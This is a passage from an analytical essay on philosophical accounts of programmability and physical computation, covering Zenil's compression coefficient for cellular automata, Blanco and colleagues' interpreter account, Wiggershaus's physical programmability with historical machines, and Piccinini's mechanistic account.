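| 4 | 9.9 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 17 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 22 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 24 | 0.43 |
| Fitted line | 0.09 + 2.46x | 0.41 − 0.003x |

Rule 22 has such a high value because some inputs produce a nested, regular pattern that compresses well, while others produce a disordered one that doesn't. Changing a single cell can switch the rule from one pattern to the other. Zenil calls such a switch a phase transition, by analogy with physics, and found clear ones at inputs 8, 14, 17 and 20. The gap between the compressed lengths of the two kinds of pattern widens as the run gets longer, so c keeps rising.

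Rules 1 and 30 have almost the same value of ℂ because, for each rule, the compressed lengths differ little between inputs. Rule 1 gives a simple pattern for every input, and Rule 30 gives a random-looking one for practically every input. Zenil acknowledges that grouping them may seem odd, but holds that neither can carry information from its input to its output. The calculation of ℂ does not settle whether that is true of Rule 30, or whether a high ℂ means that anyone can program the system.

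Pairs of equivalent rules provide a check on the measure. Exchanging the colours or reversing the row changes how a rule looks but not what it can do, so ideally both versions would have the same ℂ. Rules 41 and 97 nearly do. Rules 54 and 147 differ by a third, because every input consists of black cells on a white background, which becomes white on black when the colours are exchanged. The two papers of 2012 contain a more serious mismatch. Zenil names Rules 122 and 89 as highly sensitive to their starting conditions, but Rule 89 is Rule 45 with both the colours and the sides exchanged, and Rule 45 has a value of 0.026, close to the bottom of the table. Either one of these reports is mistaken or the measure puts the same system near both ends of the scale.

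The values also depend on when the runs stop. Rules 54 and 110 both have a ℂ of 0.27, but their sequences are very different. One climbs from 1.8 to 4.8 over its first ten entries and is levelling off by the end. The other climbs from 0.35 to only 1.4, mostly in the last few entries. Lines through the first ten entries have slopes of about 0.38 and 0.12 respectively. The slopes agree only when the remaining entries are included, and longer runs would probably separate them again, since one sequence is flattening and the other is rising faster. Zenil expects a system that is going to change its behaviour to do so early, by analogy with the theorem that most programs halt soon or never. But that theorem allows exceptions, and the second sequence may be one.

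Dividing by t affects the result more than it seems to. The pattern of an elementary automaton can spread by one cell on each side at every step, so the area of the record grows with the square of t. Rule 22's differences grow in proportion to that area, so they still grow in proportion to t after Zenil divides them by t, and the slope is the rate of that growth. Zenil mentions that one could divide by the area instead. That would have made Rule 22's sequence almost flat and its value, the highest in the table, close to zero.

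### Positive values and universal machines

By Zenil's definition, a system U computes if its coefficient ℂ(U) > 0 for some t and n greater than zero. He calls a system with ℂ = 0 a 0-computer and says it is not a computer in any intuitive sense. His example is Rule 255, which turns every cell black at the first step and keeps it black, whatever the input.

The words "for some t and n" mean that a single positive slope is enough, and that no number of slopes at or below zero can prove that a system doesn't compute. Some obvious computers could otherwise fail the definition. Suppose a machine reads its input, works out an answer and stops. Its records then stop growing, so the differences between them stay fixed while t increases, and c falls towards zero. Over long runs the slope is at or below zero, however different the answers were. The machine meets the definition only if the slope is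 positive over some shorter set of runs, while the differences are still growing faster than t. In the 2013 paper, Zenil leaves out "some" and requires ℂ > 0 "for t, n > 0". If he means all values of t and n, a machine that stops would fail.

In *On the Dynamic Qualitative Behaviour of Universal Computation*, Zenil (2012) also conjectures that if U is a machine capable of efficient universal behaviour, then ℂ(U) > 0. A positive value, even a large one, does not make a system universal. Zenil's example is Rule 22, which has the highest value in the table but seems to him restricted to a small number of possible histories. In his less careful first version, in 2009, he wrote that a system is capable of universal computation if its coefficient is large, and then denied that a large coefficient implies universality.

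He offers five observations in support. Three are general: the coefficient reflects a system's ability to react to stimuli, universal systems have to carry information from input to output, and trivial or random-looking systems can't do this. The other two are about measured values. Trivial systems have values slightly below zero, while Rule 110, which is universal, and Rule 54, which Wolfram suspected was universal, appear next to each other with a positive value.

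The general observations make the conjecture plausible for trivial systems, since a rule that does the same thing whatever the input can't be programmed. For random-looking systems, the conjecture needs to establish that they can't transmit information, so that claim can't also serve as evidence. The measurements include only one known universal case, because Rule 110 and its equivalents were the only elementary rules known to be universal when Zenil wrote. The agreement between Rules 110 and 54 depends on the length of the runs. Zenil nevertheless writes in *What is Nature-like Computation?*, also published in 2012, that it is "clear" that a universal system has a positive ℂ.

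Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations, which suggests that Rule 30 is universal. Zenil points out that if his conjecture is true, Rule 30's low ℂ would indicate that it isn't. A page later, he says that the conjecture agrees with Wolfram, because Rule 30 might be universal and still be impossible to control. Which conclusion follows depends on whether the conjecture covers only "efficient" universal machines or all of them. If it covers only efficient ones, a low ℂ shows at most that Rule 30 would be impractical to program. If it covers all of them, it conflicts with Wolfram's principle, but Zenil himself describes a counterexample to it, a universal system that behaves so as to look random.

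The value for Rule 30 is also too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. Its published slope is −0.0030, but a line through the first ten entries has a slope of about −0.02. The later entries bring the slope most of the way to zero because c falls from 0.61 to 0.24 and then climbs back to 0.43. If c kept climbing, the slope would become positive, and Rule 30 would count as a computer.

### The Game of Life

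Besides Rule 110, Zenil has applied the measure to another simple universal system, the Game of Life, which John Conway invented in 1970. It is a cellular automaton on a flat grid, where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. Patterns called glider guns emit them, and patterns called eaters absorb them. Mathematicians proved the Game of Life universal by showing how to build logic gates and circuits from these parts.

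Zenil examined the Game of Life in a separate case study. In *What is Nature-like Computation?*, he reports that its ℂ is "large enough" and that this agrees with its universality. He gives no figure there, and the significance of the claim depends on what the value is large enough for. The definition and the conjecture require only a value above zero, and a value of zero would have been a problem for both.

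The value would be hard to compare with those of the elementary rules in any case. The Gray code orders single rows of cells, so a two-dimensional grid needs a different list of inputs. The record is also a stack of grids, one for each step, and its volume can grow with the cube of t. Dividing by t leaves even more of that growth than it does for a single row. The Game of Life could therefore have a larger ℂ than Rule 110 because of the extra dimension, whether or not it is easier to program.

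### Two limits for universal systems

Zenil's 2013 paper gives two incompatible limits for the ℂ of a universal system as t and n grow without bound. Where he defines programmability, he says that ℂ converges to 1. In a later passage on computational complexity, he says that universality guarantees that ℂ goes to infinity. He also suggests there that a system is efficient if its ℂ grows in linear time and inefficient if it grows in logarithmic time, which makes sense only if ℂ keeps growing.

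Neither 1 nor infinity fits the formula as a limit. Universality alone can't make the limit 1, because the size of ℂ depends on the units. A system that tends to 1 with lengths in bytes would tend to 8 with lengths in bits. An infinite limit is impossible for an elementary automaton with a fixed set of inputs. Its record after t steps covers roughly t² cells at about one bit each, so compressed lengths can differ by at most about t² bits. Dividing by t leaves at most about t, so the values of c lie below a line of fixed slope, and the slope fitted to them can't grow forever. This holds for every elementary rule, including Rule 110.

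Zenil defines universality as maximum programmability, so universal systems must be at the top of his scale. Whether they are depends on which limit is right. If the limit is 1, the scale could have a top of 1, but Rule 22 already scores 2.5, and Zenil doubts that Rule 22 is universal. If the limit is infinity, universal systems would eventually overtake any system whose ℂ stays finite.

The choice also affects the threshold δ, the value of ℂ above which an observer calls a system a computer. Zenil answers the complaint that δ is arbitrary by saying that laptops and brains will pass any threshold if they run for long enough. That is true only if their ℂ grows without limit. If it converges to 1, a laptop will never count as a computer for an observer who sets δ at 2.

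## Two accounts built on programs in the ordinary sense

In Zenil's account, anything that makes a system behave differently counts as programming it. Two other accounts stay closer to the ordinary sense, in which a program is a coded instruction that selects one of a machine's tasks. Javier Blanco and Pío García, of the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, developed one with Renato Cherini and Martín Diller. They use programs to explain what computing is. Nick Wiggershaus, a philosopher who wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Lille, developed the other. He explains what makes a machine programmable, but he has a separate theory of what makes it compute.

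### What an interpreter is

To programmers, an interpreter is software that reads a program and carries it out, as the Python interpreter does with Python programs. The Argentine group presented a slightly broader notion at conferences in 2010 and 2011 and used it to characterise computing systems in general. Blanco, García and Cherini (2011) give the definitions in *Convergencias y divergencias en la noción de computación*.

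They begin with behaviour, which they take to be a description of when certain events occur, chosen because someone considers them relevant. Two people who observe the same machine in different ways will therefore list different behaviours. A common choice is to record only which outputs follow which inputs. Let B be a set of possible behaviours and P a set of syntactic items, such as strings of symbols. An interpreter is a function

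i : P → B

that assigns a behaviour b to each p in P. The item p is then a program, and it codes for b. The set P is a programming language. Many programs also need data, and to keep things simple the authors treat the data as part of p.

A physical system realises the mathematical interpreter i if it can receive any p as input and systematically produce the behaviour i(p). On this account, the system then computes b by means of the program p. Like Zenil's account, this one is behavioural. The system's internal states may differ from one realisation to the next, and they don't have to be matched with those of an abstract machine.

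The group takes interpreters to be what computing devices have in common, whatever their material or design. An interpreter receives a code and produces the behaviour that the code prescribes. The group's examples are a person following the table of a Turing machine with pencil and paper, the universal Turing machine, the hardware of a modern computer executing machine code, and a shell, which carries out typed commands such as copying a file. The group offers having an interpreter as a minimal condition for a system to be computational to some degree, and one that does not depend on current technology.

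Blanco and Berti (2018), in *No hay hardware sin software*, write that a program exists only where there is an interpreter for it, which may be another program, some other mechanism or a person following rules. On this view, the same string of bits can be a program, a text or noise, depending on the software around it. An encrypted file is noise to anyone without the key. The game *Pong*, played on Atari consoles in the late 1970s, runs on a mobile phone today because other software imitates the console. Babbage never finished the Analytical Engine, but the instructions written for it still qualify as programs because a person can follow them by hand.

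Blanco and Berti call the link between a program and its behaviour prescriptive. This doesn't make the behaviour predictable, since there is no general method for determining whether a universal machine will halt. So a programmer may completely determine what a machine does without being able to predict it.

### A music box with exchangeable cylinders

Suppose a music box has a comb of four steel teeth, tuned to C, D, E and G, and takes exchangeable cylinders. Each cylinder has eight positions for each tooth, and at each position there may or may not be a pin. As the cylinder turns once, the pins pluck the teeth. One cylinder might have these pins:

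```
beat   1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
G      . . . ● . . . ●
E      . . ● . . . ● .
D      . ● . . . ● . .
C      ● . . . ● . . .
```

This cylinder plays C, D, E, G and then the same four notes again. The language P is the set of all possible cylinders. There are 4 × 8 = 32 places for pins, so P has 2³² members, or about 4.3 billion. B is the set of eight-beat tunes on these four notes, including chords and rests, and i assigns to each cylinder the tune its pins encode. The box realises i if it plays the assigned tune for whichever cylinder someone inserts. By the group's definitions, the cylinder is a program and the box computes the tune.

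If someone welds one cylinder in place, P shrinks to a single program. The box plays as well as before, but nobody can instruct it to play anything else. The size of B also depends on what the observer records. If the observer records only whether the box makes a sound, every cylinder except the blank one produces the same behaviour, so B has two members.

Blanco and colleagues use such sets to order systems. An interpreter i behaves at least as well as i′ if every behaviour of i′ is also a behaviour of i, that is, if B′ is a subset of B. A box with only the C, D and E teeth has 2²⁴ tunes, about 17 million, and the four-tooth box can play all of them. The authors also state the relation in terms of programs. The interpreter i simulates i′ if there is a function c that translates each program p′ for i′ into a program for i with the same behaviour:

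i(c(p′)) = i′(p′).

For the music boxes, c copies the pins of a three-tooth cylinder onto a four-tooth one and leaves the G row empty. The two conditions are equivalent, provided that B contains only behaviours that some program in P produces. If the large box can play every tune of the small one, then each of those tunes has a large cylinder that plays it, and c can select that cylinder. Conversely, if c exists, the large box can play every tune of the small one. The account does not require that anyone could carry out the translation mechanically, or even that c is computable.

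A stronger relation does require the machine to do this work. The interpreter i interprets i′ if its language contains a single program, int, that takes programs for i′ as input and behaves as i′ would:

(i(int))(p′) = i′(p′) for every p′ in P′.

The four-tooth box can't do this for the three-tooth box. It would need a cylinder that made it accept and play any three-tooth cylinder, but it has no way to read a second cylinder. A laptop with a loudspeaker can do it, because it can run a program that takes a chart of pins and plays the tune. The three-tooth box then corresponds to one of the many programs the laptop runs. Some systems, such as universal machines, can interpret themselves.

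This account replaces the question "Is this system computational?" with "Which behaviours can one instruct it to produce?" The answers form an ordering. Systems such as a rock or a bucket of water are at the bottom. Their behaviours are trivial, but the account does not classify them as computing nothing. Turing-complete systems are at the top, since one can program them to compute anything that a Turing machine can.

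The ordering does not rank every pair of systems. A programmable loom weaves patterns and a music box plays tunes, so neither system's behaviours include the other's. Even a universal Turing machine only prints symbols, so it ranks above the music box only if the tunes are described as strings of symbols. The ranking therefore depends on how we choose to describe behaviour.

Speed and reliability also play no part in the ordering. García and Blanco treat them separately in *Lenguajes y arquitecturas*. They distinguish programmability from effectiveness, which covers the features that make a machine fast, autonomous and reliable. Their example of how the two interact is the Harvard Mark I, a huge calculating machine that went into service during the Second World War. In 1944 the mathematician Grace Hopper and her colleague Richard Bloch rewrote its routines and cut the programs' running time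 by 36 per cent. Until then, people had expected greater speed to come from better hardware.

### Why the group thinks philosophers forgot programs

Blanco and his co-authors argue that all the ideas from which computer science grew involved the notion of a program, and that some critics of computation later neglected it. In the 1930s, logicians were asking which problems a mechanical method could decide, while engineers had a much older tradition of building calculating machines. Babbage had designed a programmable machine without any theory of what is computable. Blanco and his co-authors infer that one can build a computer without such a theory, although people may need the theory to recognise the machine as a computer. Descartes had argued that every machine is tied to particular tasks whereas human thought is universal, a contrast that Turing's universal machine removed.

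When philosophers of mind took up computation, many of them asked whether a physical system passes through the states of a given automaton, a question that no longer involved programs. Putnam's theorem concerns automata that take no input, so they cannot receive a program. Adding inputs and outputs weakens Putnam's result to the claim that a system implements every finite automaton whose inputs and outputs match its own. The authors think that even this makes computing somewhat trivial. But someone who defines computing through interpreters can accept it, since on that definition two systems that respond alike to the same programs compute alike, whatever happens inside them.

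On this account, programmability is also a disposition, meaning that it concerns what a thing would do in the right circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, the music box would have played another tune if someone had inserted another cylinder. The labels in Putnam's argument give a rock no such disposition.

The complaint about neglect is fair to Putnam but less so to Searle, who mentioned programmability as a possible part of a better definition. Programs are also not the only remedy for the triviality argument. A machine that performs one fixed calculation can meet Chalmers's requirement about cases that did not occur, so it can have the dispositions that block the argument without having what one would ordinarily call a program.

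### Does a program presuppose a universal computer?

Zenil objects that the definition of a program Blanco gave in a talk in Stuttgart in July 2011 presupposes universality. The definition goes back to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In a 1988 talk that Blanco and Berti quote, Dijkstra said that a program turns a general-purpose computer into a special-purpose one "without the need to change a single wire".

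The objection works if "general-purpose" means universal. That reading also makes the definition too narrow, since a music box is not universal and its cylinders would not count as programs. The objection applies to a proposal by Amnon Eden and Raymond Turner, who accept a language as a programming language only if it is Turing-complete. Blanco and colleagues themselves reject that proposal. They point out that programmers accept as programming languages those of Coq and Isabelle, two systems for checking mathematical proofs, although these allow only functions that always halt. They add that even the keystrokes of a pocket calculator seem to form a simple programming language.

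Zenil's objection does not apply to the definition of an interpreter, because that definition does not mention universality. One can define P, B and i for the music box without knowing what a universal machine is. The box without a cylinder is general-purpose relative to its 4.3 billion tunes, and each cylinder turns it into a box for one tune. Universality comes in later, as a property of the systems at the top of the ordering. Dijkstra's preferred formulation also avoids the phrase "general-purpose". He described a program as an abstract symbol manipulator, which becomes concrete when someone supplies a computer to it. But that formulation mentions a computer, so it could not define computing either.

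Zenil has a second doubt, about interpreters. He describes an interpreter as something that transforms what is in a system into instructions for a computer, and he thinks such translations are hard to find for natural systems. The Argentine group uses a different notion, in which the system under study is itself the interpreter and nobody has to translate its states. Part of the difficulty remains, because an investigator must still work out which codes a natural system accepts, and it is unclear what P would be for a river.

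The authors assume in their definition that the members of P are codes. They call them syntactic but do not say what makes an input syntactic. If any input will do, a lamp realises an interpreter with two programs, "switch up" and "switch down", and the account includes everything that Zenil's does. The authors' treatment of rocks and buckets suggests that they would not object. In that case, their notion of a program matches the ordinary one only for systems high enough in the ordering that their codes can be combined and extended, as pins can on a cylinder.

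### Machines that people can reconfigure

Wiggershaus starts from machines that people make and use. In his thesis, *Mind the Gap* (2025), and his article *Physical Programmability* (2025) in the journal *Minds and Machines*, he defines physical programmability as the degree to which people can reconfigure an automaton's selected operations in a controlled way.

Wiggershaus defines an automaton as a system that can carry out a predetermined series of operations with some autonomy. He limits the definition to technical artefacts, which have both a physical structure and a function that people intend them to serve. Hurricanes and cells also go through sequences of changes, but they are not automata in his sense because no designer or user fixed those sequences in advance. Merely describing a hurricane as a sequence of operations does not make it an automaton.

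One must select the operations because a machine does many things at once. A mechanical flute player makes music, but it also vibrates and gives off heat, and someone might be able to change the heat without changing the music. To say how programmable it is, one must first choose which of these effects to consider, and the machine's function usually determines that choice.

To explain reconfiguration, Wiggershaus uses the notion of a mechanism, a set of parts whose activities together produce some phenomenon. In the music box, the turning cylinder, the pins and the teeth produce the tune. He combines this with interventionism, a theory of causation associated with James Woodward. Roughly, C causes E if manipulating C in the right way would change E. In an electrical circuit, the current equals the voltage divided by the resistance, so raising the voltage from 12 to 24 volts while the resistance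 stays at 4 ohms raises the current from 3 to 6 amperes. One can therefore use the voltage to control the current.

On this account, programming is a kind of intervention. Wiggershaus prefers this to Conrad's 1988 definition of programmability as the ability to communicate a program to a system, because he thinks talk of communicating with machines hides the physical features that make programming possible. He also objects that Zenil gives no way to distinguish programming from other interactions with a system, and does not say whose intentions decide whether the system behaves as desired. The requirement that people designed the machine for a function addresses both objections, but it does so by excluding the natural systems that interest Zenil most.

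The idea of intervening on a mechanism still has one difficulty. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if one can change the whole by changing the part, and the part by changing the whole. But nobody can change the behaviour of a whole machine without changing some of its parts, so an intervention on the whole alters two things at once. Philosophers disagree about how to handle such "fat-handed" interventions, and Wiggershaus leaves the problem open. It seems less serious for programming than for the theory of mechanisms, since someone who changes a cylinder acts on a part to change the tune.

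### Changing the input and changing the function

Wiggershaus describes a machine's operation with a function f from inputs i to outputs o:

f(i) = o.

One can change what the machine does by changing i, which gives it different data, or by changing f, which is how its outputs depend on its inputs. Only changing f counts as reprogramming. By this standard, someone who keys 7 and 5 into an adding machine, and then 8 and 6, has not reprogrammed it, whereas making it multiply would be reprogramming. For Blanco's group, by contrast, the numbers are part of p, so each pair is a different program.

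The Harvard Mark I fits Wiggershaus's distinction well. García and Blanco report that it kept instructions and numbers physically separate and in different formats, so an instruction tape could not serve as a number tape. Changing the instructions changed f, and changing the numbers changed i. The ENIAC's operators changed f by rewiring the machine, and Hopper remarked that they were in effect building a special computer for each job.

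In 1945 John von Neumann's report on the EDVAC, a planned successor to the ENIAC, described a machine that would keep instructions and data in the same memory. Almost all later computers do this, which makes it harder to distinguish f from i. A laptop's processor always does the same thing, fetching the next instruction and carrying it out. If f is the processor's function, then the contents of the memory are its input, and loading a chess program changes only i. Reprogramming a laptop would then require altering its circuits. To avoid this result, one has to count the stored program as part of the mechanism, so that loading another program changes f. Wiggershaus can do that, since a mechanism can include the state of its memory. But whether a program belongs to f or to i then depends on how one delimits the mechanism, and the definition alone does not settle that.

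The Argentine group accepts this consequence more readily. They think the boundary between hardware and software shifts with the level of description, and that an engineer can build the same operation into circuits or write it as code. They also need no boundary between program and data, so they cannot say how making an adding machine multiply differs from giving it new numbers.

### Flutes, looms and Colossus

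Programmability in Wiggershaus's sense comes in degrees, and he uses old machines to show them. In the ninth century the Banu Musa, three scholarly brothers in Baghdad, built a flute player that ran on water. A rotating drum with teeth moved small levers, which opened and closed the flute's nine holes. Once the machine was running, it always played the same melody, and nobody could change it without taking the machine apart. It was an automaton but not a programmable one. On a Jacquard loom, a chain of punched cards determined the woven pattern, and operators could exchange the cards. These machines and the later ones differ in where the instructions are:

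| Machine | What fixes the sequence of operations | How users can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Banu Musa flute player | A toothed drum inside the machine | Only by rebuilding it |
| Jacquard loom | A chain of punched cards | By exchanging the cards |
| ENIAC as first built | Cables between its units | By rewiring |
| Harvard Mark I | Instructions on a tape | By exchanging the tape |
| Stored-program computer | Instructions in the same memory as the data | By loading other instructions |

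The table sorts machines by how people set them up, which is one thing historians have meant by degrees of programmability. Wiggershaus instead defines the degree as the share of possible functions that people can make a machine implement. For computing machines, he takes the computable functions as the upper limit, so a general-purpose computer has the highest degree. He admits that other operations have no such limit, since nobody has defined the set of all possible melodies or weaving patterns. The four-tooth music box can play every tune its comb allows but almost none of the tunes a piano can. He therefore judges each degree relative to a chosen operation.

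Even for computing, it is unclear what "share" means. A machine that users can set only to add some fixed number to its input has infinitely many possible functions, one for each number. A universal machine also has infinitely many. Neither set is a definite fraction of the computable functions. The universal machine's functions do include all those of the adding machine, but comparing them this way uses the ordering by inclusion that Blanco's group had already proposed.

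It can also be hard to find out what a machine could do. Konrad Zuse's Z3, an early German computer, had no instruction for conditional branching, which means choosing the next step according to an earlier result. Many people regard this ability as necessary for a universal machine. The computer scientist Raúl Rojas showed that a looping program can do without it by working out both alternatives and cancelling the unwanted one. For example, if a program should give 5 in one case and 9 in another, it can compute a number t that is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and then compute 5t + 9(1 − t). Rojas argued that the Z3 could in principle compute whatever a stored-program machine can. Zuse had not designed it to be universal, so if programmability is measured by the functions a machine could compute, the Z3 is far more programmable than its designer or users had reason to think.

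Colossus was a secret electronic machine that the British built between 1943 and 1945 to help decrypt German teleprinter messages. Popular histories often call it the first programmable electronic computer, but Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley disputed this in 2018. They hold that a programmable device must carry out a sequence of distinct operations over time and let its users define new sequences. In their view, Colossus followed a program because it carried out such a sequence, but it was not programmable because its users could not fundamentally alter the sequence.

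Wiggershaus objects that their definition classes a machine only as programmable or not, and does not specify which interactions with it count as reprogramming. Under his own definition, the answer depends on the selected operation. Colossus applied a logical test to a message and counted how often the test succeeded, and its operators chose the test with switches and plugs. If the selected operation is the cycle of reading, testing and counting, the operators could not reconfigure it. If it is the particular count, they reconfigured it whenever they chose a new test, so Colossus was programmable to a small degree. This explains how historians can agree about how the machine worked and still disagree about whether it was programmable, but it gives them no reason to choose one operation over the other.

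### A property of machines, some of which compute

The abstract of Wiggershaus's article presents programmability as a way to identify and classify programmable systems, including computing ones. He does not offer it as a criterion for computing. A Jacquard loom is programmable in his sense, but its operation is weaving. His account of computing does not require programmability either. In the thesis he argues that a physical object computes when people use it to stand for an abstract computation and its physical states change in suitable ways. He applies this to both a stored-program computer and the MONIAC, a machine that uses flowing water, and he says that nothing in the theory depends on running a program.

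Anyone who tried to turn his definition into a criterion would have to decide which programmable automata count as computers. If all of them do, then looms and music boxes compute. If only those whose selected operation is computing do, then we need to know what computing is before we can apply the criterion. Blanco and his colleagues in effect choose the first option. They say that whatever realises an interpreter computes the behaviours that its programs code for, and a tune or a woven pattern is a behaviour. They can soften this by placing looms low in the ordering, but they still have to accept that looms compute.

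The two accounts also part over what a program is and who does the programming:

| | Blanco and colleagues | Wiggershaus |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a program | Any code to which an interpreter assigns a behaviour, data included | Several kinds of thing; in a machine, whatever fixes how its outputs depend on its inputs |
| Who does the programming | Whoever or whatever supplies the code | People who intend a sequence of operations |
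| Keying new numbers into an adding machine | Running a new program | Supplying new data |
| A Jacquard loom | Computes its patterns | Is programmable, but weaves |

Machine learning shows how the two accounts differ over who does the programming. Blanco (2024), in *Cognición computacional*, notes that machine-learned classifiers are the output of a training program, and that some authors hesitate to call them programs at all. They count as programs under the 2011 definitions, because a computer takes the trained network as code and produces the corresponding behaviour, even though nobody wrote the code by hand. Wiggershaus sees a problem, because people do not determine in advance what such a system will do the way a loom operator does by choosing cards.

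He also leaves open how his definition applies to several kinds of computer. Some philosophers think that analogue computers produce their results without a sequence of steps, which would leave no series of operations to reconfigure. Measuring a quantum computer can disturb its state, which complicates the idea of controlling it. Phones and laptops accept new input while a program is running, and it is unclear whether someone tapping the screen is reprogramming the device or only using it. Blanco's group avoids the last question by assuming that all the data come with the program. Interactive use does not fit that assumption easily, because a user's next input may depend on the machine's last output.

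Both accounts give little detail about machines that nobody can instruct. A device that takes no input and always prints 12 has at most one program in the group's sense, so it belongs near the bottom of their ordering, however hard its calculation is. On Wiggershaus's account it is not programmable, but he can still say that it computes.

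## Does a machine that cannot be reprogrammed compute?

People built calculating devices long before they built programmable ones. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek clockwork from the first or second century BC, calculated the positions of the planets. *Computing Hardware*, an online textbook from Kansas State University, calls such devices "fixed-program computers" because their structure determines what they can do. If a system computes only to the degree that someone can program it, either these devices did not compute or they were programmable in a sense their owners would not have recognised.

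In Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a device can compute even if no one can program it, and programmability distinguishes some computing devices from others.

### What a computing mechanism is

Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to generate output strings from input strings, following a general rule that applies to all the relevant strings. The output may also depend on the mechanism's internal states. Piccinini (2003) first worked out this account in *Computations and Computers in the Sciences of Mind and Brain* to clarify the dispute about whether brains compute.

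A string is a row of digits, and a digit is a state or component that belongs to one of a finite number of types. Engineers can't group a circuit's voltages into 0s and 1s arbitrarily, because its components must respond alike to voltages of the same type and be able to respond differently to voltages of different types. The rock in the morning sun also had states labelled 0 and 1, but no part of the rock responded alike to the temperatures T and T+2.

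One of Piccinini's examples is a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers. It adds the digits in each column, starting from the right, and passes any carry to the next column. For 7 + 5 it works like this:

```
carries   1 1 1
7         0 1 1 1
5         0 1 0 1
sum       1 1 0 0   (12)
```

An adder circuit's wiring has to bring the right digits together at the right time. If all the carries arrived too late, the circuit would give 0010, which is 2, instead of the correct sum. Although nobody can instruct this circuit to do anything but add, it still computes on Piccinini's account, because its function is to turn pairs of strings into their sum.

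By 2020 Piccinini had widened the definition to include analogue and neural computing. In this version, which Fuentes summarises in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, a computing system is a medium-independent mechanism whose function is to process vehicles according to a rule. Vehicles are whatever the mechanism works on, such as voltages or the spikes of a nerve cell. A device that takes two numbers X and Y and returns X to the power Y is medium-independent because it can work on voltages, gear positions or anything else that can take enough different values. A mousetrap is not, because it has to act on a mouse, whether it uses springs or a laser that drops a cage. A function is something a thing does that regularly contributes to a goal of organisms. A heart's function is to pump rather than to make noise, because only the pumping helps its owner survive.

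### Computers and calculators

Piccinini considers programmability when he ranks computing mechanisms by what they can do. A logic gate performs a trivial operation on one or two digits. A non-programmable calculator computes a considerable but finite number of functions, on inputs of limited size. An ordinary digital computer can compute any computable function until it runs out of memory or time. In a separate paper on the same question, Piccinini describes a calculator as a mechanism that performs one of several possible computations on inputs of nontrivial size, and a computer as a calculator of large capacity.

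The usual way to give a machine such capacity is to make it programmable. In *Computers* (2008), Piccinini calls a machine programmable if people can modify it to perform relatively long sequences of operations differently. This definition covers both rewiring the ENIAC and loading a file. It seems to exclude a simple pocket calculator, which carries out one short operation at a time while its user supplies the sequence.

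The 2008 paper also sorts computers into hard-wired and programmable, special-purpose and general-purpose, analogue and digital, and serial and parallel. Piccinini therefore does not require a machine to be programmable even to count as a computer.

### Objections to the mechanistic account

Fuentes, who defends the account, sorts its critics into four groups. Some argue that a mechanistic explanation must give physical details, which a computational explanation leaves out, so a computational explanation is at best a sketch of a mechanism. Others doubt that something described so abstractly can have a function. A third group, which includes Oron Shagrir, holds that a mechanism's parts don't determine which computation it performs, so one has to ask what its states represent.

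The remaining criticism, from Corey Maley, is that Piccinini's account may imply that simple devices such as locks compute. A cylinder lock responds only to the shape of the key, whatever the key is made of, so its processing seems medium-independent. Piccinini could require the mechanism to follow rules already stated without reference to any medium, but Maley thinks that neural processes would then not qualify either. A criterion based on programmability in Zenil's sense has the same problem with locks, since a lock turns for one key and stays shut for another.

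Fuentes replies to the critics that computational explanations are complete when they use basic components that many physical systems share, such as logic gates. John Symons, in *Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically*, questions more broadly whether the notion of a mechanism is fundamental or general enough. Piccinini has since changed his approach. *The Physical Signature of Computation*, which he wrote with Neal Anderson (reviewed by Kersten in 2026), presents a "robust mapping account", a stricter form of the idea that physical states match computational ones. A commentator on the Brains Blog, in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, found this move away from mechanisms surprising. The mechanistic account still appears in the book's discussion of whether nervous systems compute.

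### Six requirements

In 2007 Piccinini listed six features that a good account of computing mechanisms should have. Zenil goes through them in his 2013 paper:

| Requirement | What an account should do | Zenil's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Make it a matter of fact what a system computes | Rejects it |
| Explanation | Show how computing explains what a system does | Accepts it and thinks his account excels at it |
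| The right things compute | Include digital computers, calculators, Turing machines and finite automata | Accepts it |
| The wrong things do not compute | Exclude planetary systems, hurricanes and digestive systems | Calls it dogmatic and does not adopt it |
| Miscomputation | Explain how a computation can go wrong | Thinks it inessential |
| Taxonomy | Explain why some computing devices can do more than others | Accepts it and thinks his account excels at it |

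Zenil accepts the second requirement, which is hard to reconcile with his concession later in the same paper that his approach does not fully explain a system's behaviour and is not meant to account for its causes. Piccinini wants to know how the adder's gates and carries produce 12, and a record of the adder's inputs and outputs doesn't show this. The third requirement commits Zenil to saying that calculators compute, but his own ranking leaves that in doubt.

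### Fixed devices in Zenil's two papers

Zenil's main reply to objections based on fixed devices is that they rest on a confusion between two senses of programming. In his wide sense, the four-digit adder is programmable, because changing its inputs to 8 and 6 changes its output from 12 to 14.

The reply works less well for calculators. In the 2012 paper, Zenil calls a calculator "highly programmable". In 2013 he ranks objects by their coefficient ℂ and asks whether each exceeds the threshold δ. Brains and general-purpose computers are far above it, and lamps and rocks are below. Calculators belong to his class of specific-purpose computers, whose ℂ he gives as at least zero but less than δ. This class should therefore fail the test, yet his entry for it is "Yes/No". He probably means that observers may set the threshold on either side of such devices, since he also writes that the threshold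 is at their level.

The two papers disagree because the verbal definition and the coefficient measure different things. The definition is about whether the output depends on the input, and few devices depend on their input more completely than a calculator. The coefficient ends up at or below zero over long runs for any machine that gives its answer and then stops, as both the calculator and the adder do.

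Zenil also wants his account to include a machine that only adds one to its input, but he excludes a machine that returns its input unchanged. His account gives little support for treating them differently. Suppose that both machines receive 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and an observer records only the outputs. The first machine gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and the second gives 1, 2, 3, 4. The lists match except at the ends, so the average difference between neighbouring outputs is almost the same. Both machines' outputs also depend completely on their inputs, which was the reason for calling a calculator highly programmable.

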